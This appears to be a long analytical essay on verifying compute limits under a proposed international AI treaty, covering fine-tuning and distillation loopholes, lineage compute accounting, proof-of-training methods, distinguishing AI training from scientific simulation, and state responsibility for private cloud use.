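Training added to an existing model can use more compute than the original training did. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, released a coding model called Composer 2. It built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes continued pretraining on a code-heavy mix of data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that figure, Cursor added about three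 times as much compute as Moonshot had used.

The figure is the company's own. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) reports it instead as a quarter of the pretraining. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. If Moonshot had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the base would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor's share would be about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

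### Where MIRI and the EU draw the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone else then trains it further.

| Added tokens | Added FLOP | Share of original | MIRI's draft | EU one-third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% | No report needed | Below |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | Report and approval first | Below |
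| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 6.7% | Prohibited | Below |
| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% | Prohibited | At the line |

The trillion-token job is four times MIRI's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP, but it would have to be five times bigger to reach the EU's threshold. The two rules differ so much because they serve different purposes.

Scher and colleagues intend their post-training cap for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, because a treaty could not stop people from running the published ones but could stop large modifications. Any training of such a model counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. As worded, the cap also applies to new models. A developer could get approval for a single pretraining run of 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but not for a run of 5 × 10²³ followed by fine-tuning with 2 × 10²³. This looks like a drafting error, since the commentary mentions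 only older models. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only MIRI's sets a numerical limit on post-training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a compute threshold for deciding who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's model may lawfully use more than a third of the original training compute, but it then takes on a provider's duties, such as documenting its changes. The Commission reasons that a change of that size will significantly alter the model and that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the new risks. When the original developer does the extra training, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, however much training it adds.

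The European Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold at that time. Eight months later, Composer 2 reached nine times the threshold, according to Cursor's figures.

A modifier that can neither learn nor estimate the original compute has to use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as a systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. If the 70-billion-weight model fell into the second group, even the 100-billion-token job would exceed the threshold. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out where their model came from.

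Neither threshold would work well alone between rival states. The EU's relative test allows the most extra training for the models that start out most capable. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it allows a third of that, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 330 times MIRI's cap. A fixed cap allows bigger models less training data, because each token takes more compute. MIRI's cap allows about 238 billion tokens for a model with 70 billion weights and 41 billion for one with 405 billion.

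Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed sorting modifications by kind instead. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises their scheme, minor fine-tuning is insubstantial, while heavy fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and removing a model's safeguards are substantial. This would catch some important changes that a compute test misses because they use little compute. But B and A would soon argue about what "minor" means, and A could describe the same job as minor or heavy.

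### How many fine-tuning jobs would fill the gap?

The unexplained chip-hours at A's site were enough for 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. Using that much would take about 1,800 jobs, each training a 70-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens. A would have had to start 20 a day, with each occupying 1,000 chips for about 26 hours.

Work on that scale leaves a lot of evidence. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, customers would have paid about $96 million. Each job would have a dataset of perhaps 200 gigabytes and a finished model of 140 gigabytes. All 1,800 finished models would fit on eleven large hard disks, so A could not plausibly say that it had deleted them to save space. B could ask for the customer list, choose thirty jobs at random, and ask to see the contract, data and finished model for each.

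Few organisations have 100 billion tokens of specialist text, and the hospital group in the earlier example had one billion. If each of A's customers made a single pass through that much text, A would need about 183,000 customers to account for the gap. Alternatively, 183 jobs of a trillion tokens each would account for it, but every one of them would exceed MIRI's cap.

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors must approve any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, so they should already know about the 1,800 jobs. If A says none of its jobs needed reporting, it is claiming to have done at least 7,700 separate runs.

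A's best reply would be that fine-tuning used the chips inefficiently. At 10% utilisation instead of 45%, about 400 jobs of 100 billion tokens would account for the same chip-hours. B could check this by re-running part of a few jobs.

### What the extra compute buys

A verifier that knows how much compute a fine-tuning job used still knows little about how much the model improved. In January 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, a method called distillation. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning.

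If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the training went through them twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixth of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. The student model benefited from all the compute that went into R1, but none of that compute is counted in the student's total.

Distillation is one way to get around a compute limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four others that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers.

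Reinforcement learning is hard to judge by its compute for a different reason. It strengthens whatever the model does successfully, so it cannot strengthen a behaviour that never succeeds during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this on small models in an artificial world. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that would include a success with a new action. When this number was above a threshold, the models discovered the action and applied it across different rules, but below it training only reinforced existing behaviours. Near the threshold the result depended on chance, so two runs with the same settings and compute could produce quite different models.

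A small preparatory training job can determine what a larger one achieves. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, studied three small models on artificial tasks that combined several simple skills. Some models could perform each skill reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on how to combine the skills, reinforcement learning brought substantial gains. An inspector who looked only at compute might well dismiss the preparatory job.

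The starting model also affects how a developer should divide its compute budget. In experiments on models with 20 million to 680 million weights, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining should take most of a small budget. Once the starting model was strong enough, a growing share was better spent on reinforcement learning. This may not hold for models a thousand times larger. If it does, a state that already has strong models would lose less from a ban on pretraining than one starting from scratch.

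*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), however, found that the best performance models reach after post-training rose consistently with pretraining compute, even though the raw scores of pretrained models often did not. Pretraining compute is therefore still a good indicator of a model's potential. The same 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning is more worrying on a base model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train than on one that took 10²³, so a verifier needs to know about the base model as well as the fine-tuning job.

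A more direct approach is to test the model before and after fine-tuning. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing either the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Where testing isn't practical, it uses compute and data as substitutes. For B's purposes, this is probably the best test of whether fine-tuning produced something new. But it comes after the training, and A might submit a weaker version than the one it kept.

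### Counting a model's whole lineage

MIRI's caps apply to each run. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10²² FLOP, then continue training it in nine more runs of the same size. Each run would stay under the post-training cap, but the total would be 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost ten times the cap. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and could refuse once they noticed the pattern. But they would not see reports of runs just below 10²² FLOP, and a hundred of those would add up to about the same total.

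The EU's test has a similar gap. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, and each uses 30% of the compute that had gone into the version it received. The final model would have had 2.2 times as much training compute as the original, but no company would have crossed the one-third threshold.

The obvious remedy is to add up the compute along a model's whole line of descent:

> lineage compute = compute of this run + lineage compute of the model it started from

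Erben and colleagues write that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They would count all computation that directly changes a deployed model's weights, unless a specific exclusion applies. For its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the European Commission similarly requires developers that start from existing weights, or merge several models, to include the compute used to train them. By that count, the 70-billion-weight model would pass the threshold during its ninth additional trillion-token run.

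MIRI's draft could not apply its 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling to a model's full lineage without forbidding any further training of the 50 to 100 existing models already above it. A better rule would reset each existing model's count to zero when the agreement takes effect, then allow 10²³ FLOP of further training along any line of descent. Two teams that started from the same open model would each have a full allowance. If they later averaged their weights into one model, the rule would have to add together the compute both teams had used. Otherwise, developers could get around the limit by training ten copies separately and combining them.

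Drafters would also have to decide when one model counts as descended from another. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including examples the developer discarded, but exclude the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. A practical reason for leniency is that the public internet now contains a great deal of AI-generated text, and nobody could trace it all. But in a treaty, this exclusion would let a state train a new model on the outputs of a much larger one without counting the larger model's training compute.

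A smaller question of the same sort is whether the compute used for generation in reinforcement learning counts as training. If generation takes 77% of a job's FLOP, as in the earlier example, excluding it reduces a job of 4 × 10²³ FLOP to 9 × 10²², which is below MIRI's cap. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights. This probably includes generation, but the definition should make that explicit.

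### Evidence for a fine-tuning claim

According to Ansari, no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm reported training compute or to check whether developers have used fine-tuning or distillation to avoid a threshold. A verifier would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

The simplest method is a chain of fingerprints. Before each job, A submits fingerprints of the starting model, the data and the settings. Afterwards, it submits a fingerprint of the finished model. If the starting model is open, B can download it and compute its fingerprint independently.

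Outside parties can also have evidence of fine-tuning. Cursor did not name its base model when it launched Composer 2, and The Decoder reports that the model's identity came out after Kimi employees examined the product. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot confirmed the base model and said Cursor had used Fireworks AI's platform. If a state said it had fine-tuned another developer's model, that developer and the hosting company might both have records, and one of them might be abroad.

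If B can get both sets of weights into a machine that the two sides trust, it can also measure how far apart they are:

> relative distance = size of (new weights − old weights) ÷ size of old weights

Here "size" means the square root of the sum of the squares. Two models with the same design but different random starting weights end up almost unrelated, so their relative distance is about √2, or 1.4. A lightly fine-tuned model usually stays far closer to its parent. If the fine-tuning used an adapter, B can also check that the difference has the simple mathematical form that two narrow tables would produce.

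A small distance between two models' weights is good evidence that one descends from the other, but poor evidence of how much training took place. After 10,000 equal updates, the weights end up 10,000 steps from where they started if every update pushes in the same direction, but only about 100 steps away if the directions are random. A developer can also hide descent by shuffling the order of a model's internal units, which changes the distance but not the model's answers. An inspector who suspects this can try to match the units up again.

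In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", a way to verify the training process itself. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model) and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that each leads to the next checkpoint, within a tolerance for rounding errors. Other researchers soon exploited this tolerance by inventing checkpoints so close together that every step fell within it. This let them forge a training history with less computation than real training.

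In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a "proof of training data" that relies on memorisation. If A says it trained on a batch of medical records between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the fifth should improve on the fourth at predicting those records by more than it does on similar records that neither had seen. This test catches many of the earlier forgeries, but it can miss small additions to the data, which could be what B is worried about, given how much DeepSeek gained from 800,000 examples.

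Making training exactly repeatable would remove the tolerance that the forgers used. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), report that doing this for a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips still lack an efficient repeatable method.

Re-running still requires A to reveal its data and weights to some trusted machine. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it lets a verifier check that someone carried out a computation correctly without seeing the inputs. The obstacle has been the amount of computation these proofs require. VeriLoRA can prove one step of adapter training on a model with 13 billion weights, but each proof takes about 250 seconds on an A100, so one such chip would need 29 days to prove 10,000 steps. VeriLoRA also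 proves a simplified version of the arithmetic, which differs slightly from what the training chips did.

Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the compute needed for large-scale training by about 500,000. At that rate, A's entire 100,000-chip site would need about 15 years to prove one of its 1,800 jobs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could cut the training-side overhead to between 2% and 10%, though nobody has yet measured the overhead of the complete system. The developer would submit fingerprints of its plan and of intermediate results as training proceeds, while taps recorded fingerprints of the network traffic. The verifier would then challenge random steps, and the developer would repeat each one on its own chips and produce a proof that the results match all the fingerprints. The researchers estimate that a deployable prototype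 would take about three years, and they list thirteen unsolved problems.

Like most verification research, the design is for pretraining. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Composer 2 involved both, so even a working prototype could not have confirmed how much of its training Cursor had done.

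## Can scientific computing explain heavy use of AI chips?

State A could also say that its 48 million unexplained chip-hours went to science. The chips might have run simulations, which calculate how a physical system such as the atmosphere behaves, or trained an AI model on scientific data such as protein sequences. A ceiling on training doesn't apply to simulations, but if A says it trained a scientific model, it has admitted to training and has to argue that this kind is allowed.

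The amount is large but possible. It would occupy about 22,000 chips for 90 days, and Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 37,600 GPUs. Nvidia plans to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of its Blackwell chips, for the US Department of Energy, according to ITPro's *Nvidia just announced new supercomputers and an open AI model family* (2025). If those chips match the B200, a common Blackwell model, Solstice could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours at 40% utilisation.

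### Traces that a simulation leaves

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores values such as temperature and wind for each one. It uses the values in neighbouring boxes to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until the end of the forecast. Rounding errors can build up from step to step, so simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. AI training tolerates much less precision and mostly uses numbers with 16 bits or fewer, which hold about three significant digits at best.

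The network traffic differs too. In a weather simulation, each chip mostly sends the edges of its block to its neighbours. If a block is 200 boxes on each side, with ten 64-bit values per box, its six faces come to about 19 megabytes per step, compared with 1.34 terabytes per exchange in the DeepSeek-R1 example. But some simulations use Fourier transforms, which require every chip to exchange data with every other, so their traffic may look more like training. The proposed limit of one megabyte per second would also severely slow a genuine simulation spread over several groups of chips.

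Power use is harder to interpret. During training, power often dips at each weight update, while a simulation may repeat its steps much faster and pause now and then to save results. But scientific programs don't share a single pattern. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU jobs on scientific clusters, notes that even programs in the same area can have very different algorithms and system requirements. Some molecular dynamics and protein-folding programs now contain AI models.

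Records are probably better evidence than sensor readings. Many simulation programs, such as GROMACS for molecules and OpenFOAM for fluids, are public. Computing centres often award time months ahead to research groups that apply for it, and their scheduling software logs who ran each job and on how many chips. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes centres that combine these logs with measurements of GPU use, partly to catch users who reserve GPUs and leave them idle. If a large project takes four million chip-hours, A would need to produce twelve such projects, each with an application, a team and saved results.

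Published results help confirm that the work was real. A weather forecast is especially good evidence, because the weather service issued it before anyone knew what the weather would be. But a forecast doesn't show how much computing it took. Whoever ran it could have used 500 chips and claimed to have used 5,000.

### Can a classifier recognise a simulation?

Researchers have mostly trained classifiers to tell AI jobs apart from one another. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, collected 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster at MIT and tried to identify 26 types of neural network from one minute of readings from seven GPU sensors. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job and 83% of the time on readings from the first minute, when many jobs are still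 loading data. All the jobs were AI training, so the study did not test classifiers on simulations.

Of the 1,404 runs in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 65 were scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies that attract one another. The classifier's 98.2% accuracy is for the whole collection. Even a perfect score on those 65 runs would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 4.5% on such jobs.

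The current-probe tests in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* covered 25 non-AI cases, none of which was a full simulation. One was an idle chip, and each of the others repeated a single operation, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. A real simulation combines many such operations and may run on thousands of chips.

Computing centres have more realistic data. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) released long-term logs from a national centre and found that AI jobs accounted for a larger share of energy use than of jobs or running time. An average like that can't identify an individual job. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* calls automatic classification "feasible but challenging", because jobs vary so much in length and size. These centres were also trying to help users work efficiently, whereas B has to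 worry about a user who disguises training as a simulation.

### Why number precision is becoming a weaker test

A verifier that could see a chip using its 64-bit circuits would have good reason to think the chip was running a simulation. Recent AI chips have much less of this hardware relative to their AI capacity. The table uses rates from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) and the H100's 64-bit rate from *Rubin HPC* (Hardwareluxx, 2026).

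| Nvidia chip | 64-bit rate (trillion FLOP per second) | 8-bit rate (trillion FLOP per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 120 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 4,500 | 3,750 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |

To make up for this, software can emulate 64-bit arithmetic on the low-precision units. One method uses remainders so that every multiplication involves only small numbers. To multiply 23 by 17, the software could divide both numbers by 7, 8 and 9 and keep the remainders, which are 2, 7 and 5 for 23 and 3, 1 and 8 for 17. It multiplies each pair and takes remainders again, which gives 6, 7 and 4. The only number from 0 to 503 with those three remainders is 391, the right answer.

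Uchino and colleagues need at least 12 such divisors to match 64-bit precision on 8-bit floating-point units. Each divisor requires three matrix multiplications, so one 64-bit matrix multiplication becomes at least 36 8-bit ones. A B300 could still reach 125 trillion 64-bit operations per second this way, about a hundred times its native rate, ignoring the work of splitting and reassembling the numbers. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach to 4-bit units.

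Emulation is already in ordinary use. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* (2025) describes it as part of the company's standard library for matrix arithmetic. A later version of the library can choose between two emulation methods automatically, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах*. A chemistry program that uses the library could keep a chip's low-precision matrix units busy all day, as AI training does.

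Only some simulations can use emulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26* (2026), AMD says that less than 10% of scientific workloads rely on the dense matrix multiplication that emulation speeds up. It lists fluid dynamics, particle transport and classical molecular dynamics among the workloads that still run best on native 64-bit hardware. AMD competes with Nvidia and wants to sell such hardware, so its figure may be low. In ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий*, Nvidia's Dan Ernst says emulation is at least as accurate as native hardware, while AMD's Nicholas Malaya says it starts to fail in fields such as combustion, where small errors can grow.

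State B should therefore ask State A which simulations it ran. Busy matrix units would fit quantum chemistry much better than weather, because a conventional weather simulation would leave most of them idle. A lack of 64-bit work wouldn't disprove a weather claim, though, because the European forecasting centre ECMWF has run its main forecasts in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021. A B300 does 75 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

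Heavy use of native 64-bit circuits is still evidence against training, because training on H100s would take about fifteen times as long in 64 bits as in 16 bits. It isn't proof under a limit as low as MIRI's, because at 45% utilisation, A's 48 million chip-hours would be enough for 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of 64-bit training, five times that limit.

### Ways to check a simulation claim

Baker and colleagues list several ways to deal with non-AI work in AI data centres, such as moving it to ordinary processors or to chips built for the specific task. This is feasible for some work, since Japan's Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022 without any GPUs. But research groups have rewritten many programs for GPUs, and moving these back to ordinary processors would take time and use more electricity.

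Buying GPUs designed for science would not solve the problem, because they can also be fast at AI work. The MI430X, which AMD expects to release in 2027, will do 288 trillion native 64-bit operations per second. It will also do 9.2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which is a quarter of the rate of AMD's main AI chip but about the same as a B200's. Computing centres also want to do scientific computing and AI on one machine. NVIDIA (2026) says that Blue Lion, a German supercomputer due in 2027, will support conventional simulation, machine learning and surrogate models, which are AI models trained to imitate a simulation.

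Baker and colleagues also suggest that the operator could do the task with a neural network, so that the verifier can check it like any other AI job. Such a network, called a surrogate model, has to be trained first. Darío Gil, a US energy under secretary, describes the usual cycle in ServerNews' *Американская «Миссия Генезис» будет во многом полагаться на «ненастоящие» FP64-вычисления*. A 64-bit simulation generates examples, and the surrogate trained on them often gives answers 10 to 100 times faster. The operator would then have to explain both the simulations and the training run.

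If the work stays on AI chips, the verifier needs a check designed for it. Long simulations usually save their state at intervals, so the verifier could pick a saved state at random and repeat the next hundred steps on a trusted machine. The repeated stretch would have to be short, or the program would have to add numbers in a fixed order, because tiny rounding differences eventually cause a weather simulation to produce different weather.

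Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Suppose A says it multiplied two matrices, X and Y, to get Z. B can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

> X × (Y × r) = Z × r

up to rounding. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the original multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹² operations and the check about 6 × 10⁸, or 3,300 times fewer. A wrong Z would almost certainly fail. A correct one shows that A had the answer, but A might have calculated it the year before.

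Inspectors could also read the code, or run software that classifies it. A backward pass is one sign of AI training, but weather services also run their models backwards, to adjust the starting conditions until the forecast fits recent observations. A clearer sign is a large set of weights that the program keeps changing and then saves for later use. Inspectors would also need proof that the code they inspected was the code that ran.

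For work that isn't sensitive, the easiest option is to let inspectors see everything. Climate and astrophysics groups already publish much of their code and data. An agreement could require open access for any large simulation on AI chips, with a separate procedure for the few that a state wants to keep secret, such as weapons physics.

### Models trained on scientific data

Suppose A says instead that it trained scientific models. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string of four letters. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, learned by filling in missing parts of protein data. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and Nvidia, learned to predict the next letter of DNA. Training these models uses the chips in much the same way as training a language model, so readings from a power meter or network tap probably wouldn't show which kind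 of model was being trained.

EvolutionaryScale reports that its largest ESM3 model, with 98 billion weights, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at six FLOP per weight per letter. Weather and materials models can take far less compute. Microsoft trained its weather model Aurora on 32 A100s for about two and a half weeks, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. MACE-MP-0, a materials model from 2023, took about 2,600 A100-hours, which is less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP even if the chips ran at their 16-bit peak throughout.

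| Model | Field | Training FLOP | Under MIRI's draft | Runs needed to fill A's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Over the ceiling | 35 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Just over the ceiling | 72 |
| Aurora | Weather | 6 × 10²¹ | No report needed | 13,000 |
| MACE-MP-0 | Materials | Under 3 × 10²¹ | No report needed | Over 26,000 |

Weather and materials models are too small to explain the gap unless A trained thousands of them. Biology models are large enough, but any model the size of Evo 2 would have needed special authorisation under MIRI's draft. If A had that authorisation, B would already know about the runs.

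The remaining dispute is about the data and the finished model. Heim and colleagues write that cloud providers need direct access to a customer's code and data to confirm what type of data a training run used. B would need to sample the training data on a machine that both sides trust, and a few samples wouldn't be enough. If 5% of Evo 2's training data had been ordinary text, that would have been 465 billion tokens, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

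Testing the finished model would help B, because a model that has seen only DNA can't answer questions in English or write software. The model's design wouldn't be enough to tell B what it was trained on. Evo 2, for example, reads each letter of DNA as one byte, and the same network could learn from English text. B would also need evidence, such as a chain of fingerprints, that A had handed over the model it actually trained.

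### Should some fields be exempt?

An agreement could exempt scientific fields so that a limit on general AI doesn't hold back medicine or forecasting. President Biden's executive order on AI did the reverse for biology, lowering its reporting threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The protein model ESM3 used ten times the lower threshold. The order ended before regulators settled how much other data a model could include before its training was no longer "primarily" biological.

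The case for a stricter biological threshold is that some scientific models are themselves dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing a drug-design model to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Designing a molecule is much easier than making it. Even so, the work ran on an in-house server, and no plausible compute threshold would have caught it. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data to reduce the risk of misuse, but its weights are public, so others could fine-tune it on the missing data.

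The right exemption depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A protein model is unlikely to become the superintelligence MIRI fears, so MIRI's technical body could reasonably authorise one above the ceiling. If the agreement also covers biological weapons, the same model may need more scrutiny than a chatbot. Weather models of Aurora's size hardly need an exemption, because they fall below MIRI's reporting threshold. Biology has the most to gain from an exemption, but a blanket one would also be most dangerous there.

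A blanket exemption for "science" would be worse, since a developer could describe almost any capable language model as a research tool. Authorising runs one at a time would be safer, with the permitted data fixed beforehand and the model tested afterwards for general abilities and dangerous biological capabilities.

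## Who answers for private firms and foreign cloud customers?

A government may know little about how the AI chips in its country are used, because companies own most of them and rent many to other companies, some of them abroad. If other states ask about the 48 million unexplained chip-hours, state A might truthfully reply that a private firm used them and that no ministry knew what for. Whether that excuses A depends on whether the firm's conduct counts as A's own and, if not, whether A had a duty to prevent it.

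### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds all states. Under the articles, a state does not automatically answer for what people do on its territory. Four of them matter most here:

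- Article 4 covers the state's own organs. If a defence ministry's laboratory trains a forbidden model, the state has trained it.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a state appointed a private company to inspect data centres, a false certificate from that company would be the state's act.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
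- Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

State control over a private group is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, subsidies and cheap electricity would not make a company's training run the state's act, and state ownership alone probably wouldn't either. An accuser would need evidence of something like a state order to carry out that run.

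Adoption is rarer but easier to see. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the court ruled that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. A government that took over a firm's forbidden model and kept training it would be in a similar position, but a minister's praise for the model probably would not be enough to make the training an act of the state.

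The court also found that Iran was in breach before its leaders endorsed the students' actions, because it had failed to protect the embassy. This finding is more useful for compute because it did not depend on whom the students were working for. In 1949 the court had held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters, without establishing who laid them. It inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, and held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

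A host government could hardly claim to be unaware of a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, but it might well not know what the chips were doing. Its duty to prevent violations on its territory usually requires reasonable effort, known as due diligence, rather than guaranteed success. That duty applies only if there is a rule to violate, and general international law has no rule against training a large model, so an agreement would have to create one.

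### Duties to control private firms

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. Members must also apply these criminal laws to their own nationals abroad and give each other legal assistance. The rule on nationals covers only individuals, so it applies to an engineer working overseas but not to a company's foreign subsidiary.

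In the version of MIRI's draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, each party agrees not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the ceilings, and must report smaller runs by those entities as well as its own. For rented compute, the state with jurisdiction could be the one where the chips are, where their owner is based, or where the customer is based, so the draft should specify which.

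"Not permit" is also ambiguous. If it means that no forbidden run may happen, a state is in breach even when a firm deceives it and carries one out. If it means that the state must ban such runs and make a reasonable effort to find them, not knowing about a run could be a good defence. The draft requires a party that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it, which suggests that the drafters expected some runs to start without the government's knowledge.

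A sensible compromise would excuse a state deceived by a firm if the state stops the run, gives the verifier the model and the records, and prosecutes the firm. The state would also have to support its claim of ignorance with evidence that it had a law in force and inspectors who used it.

### A customer in A, an owner in B and chips in C

Suppose a firm based in state A rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. A company based in state B owns the chips and keeps them in a data centre in state C. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling. A fourth state, D, notices the power draw and asks C to explain it.

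| Records | Who holds them | Who can most easily demand them |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, chip inventory, visitor logs | The data centre in C | C |
| Customer's identity, contract, payments, chip-hours | The owner in B, perhaps with copies in C | B, or C for the copies |
| Code, training data, finished model, reason for the run | The firm in A | A |

C can confirm that the chips were busy, but it needs B's help to learn who rented them and A's help to learn why. Requests for legal assistance between states often take months, but MIRI's draft allows five days. By the time C gets an answer, the firm may have downloaded its model to A, and the owner may have wiped the disks for the next customer.

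B could order its company to hand over records stored in C. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after it had trouble obtaining data that American providers kept abroad, as Heim and colleagues recount. But the company may face contradictory orders if C's privacy law forbids the handover. An agreement could avoid much of this conflict by requiring every large data centre to keep customer and billing records on site, and by making consent to inspection a condition of renting.

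### What the owner knows about its customer

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses, in addition to the chip-hour and network records described earlier. Providers also monitor power use, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are.

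Providers do not normally inspect or keep a customer's code, data or training settings, so the owner in B could not say what the model was for. It could say who rented the chips and for how long. It might also be able to tell from power and traffic patterns whether the chips were used for training, though classifiers that do this have limits.

The customer's identity is less certain than the number of chip-hours used, because a customer can give false details or rent through a shell company. Heim and colleagues suggest using the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which includes finding out who ultimately owns the customer. Only a few customers rent enough chips to train the largest models, so a provider could check each of them thoroughly. It could also ask a customer to justify unusual use, as a bank asks about a suspicious transfer.

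None of this helps when the developer owns the data centre, as Google and Meta do. No independent party then holds the billing records, and the company gains from a false report both as developer and as data centre operator. Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower schemes or direct inspection for such sites.

### Which state should make the declaration?

If hosts declare, no chip is counted twice, because each chip is in exactly one place. The host, C, can also send an inspector or cut the power. But C may know nothing about the customer, and it may not ask for fear of losing the investment. Heim and colleagues compare this risk to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

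The owner's state, B, has better access to the customer records, and its company can end the service at once. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips because a seller has little influence over a chip after the sale, while a cloud provider can monitor how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. This rule would be politically awkward because American companies own much of the world's rented compute, so other states would see it as American policing of their territory.

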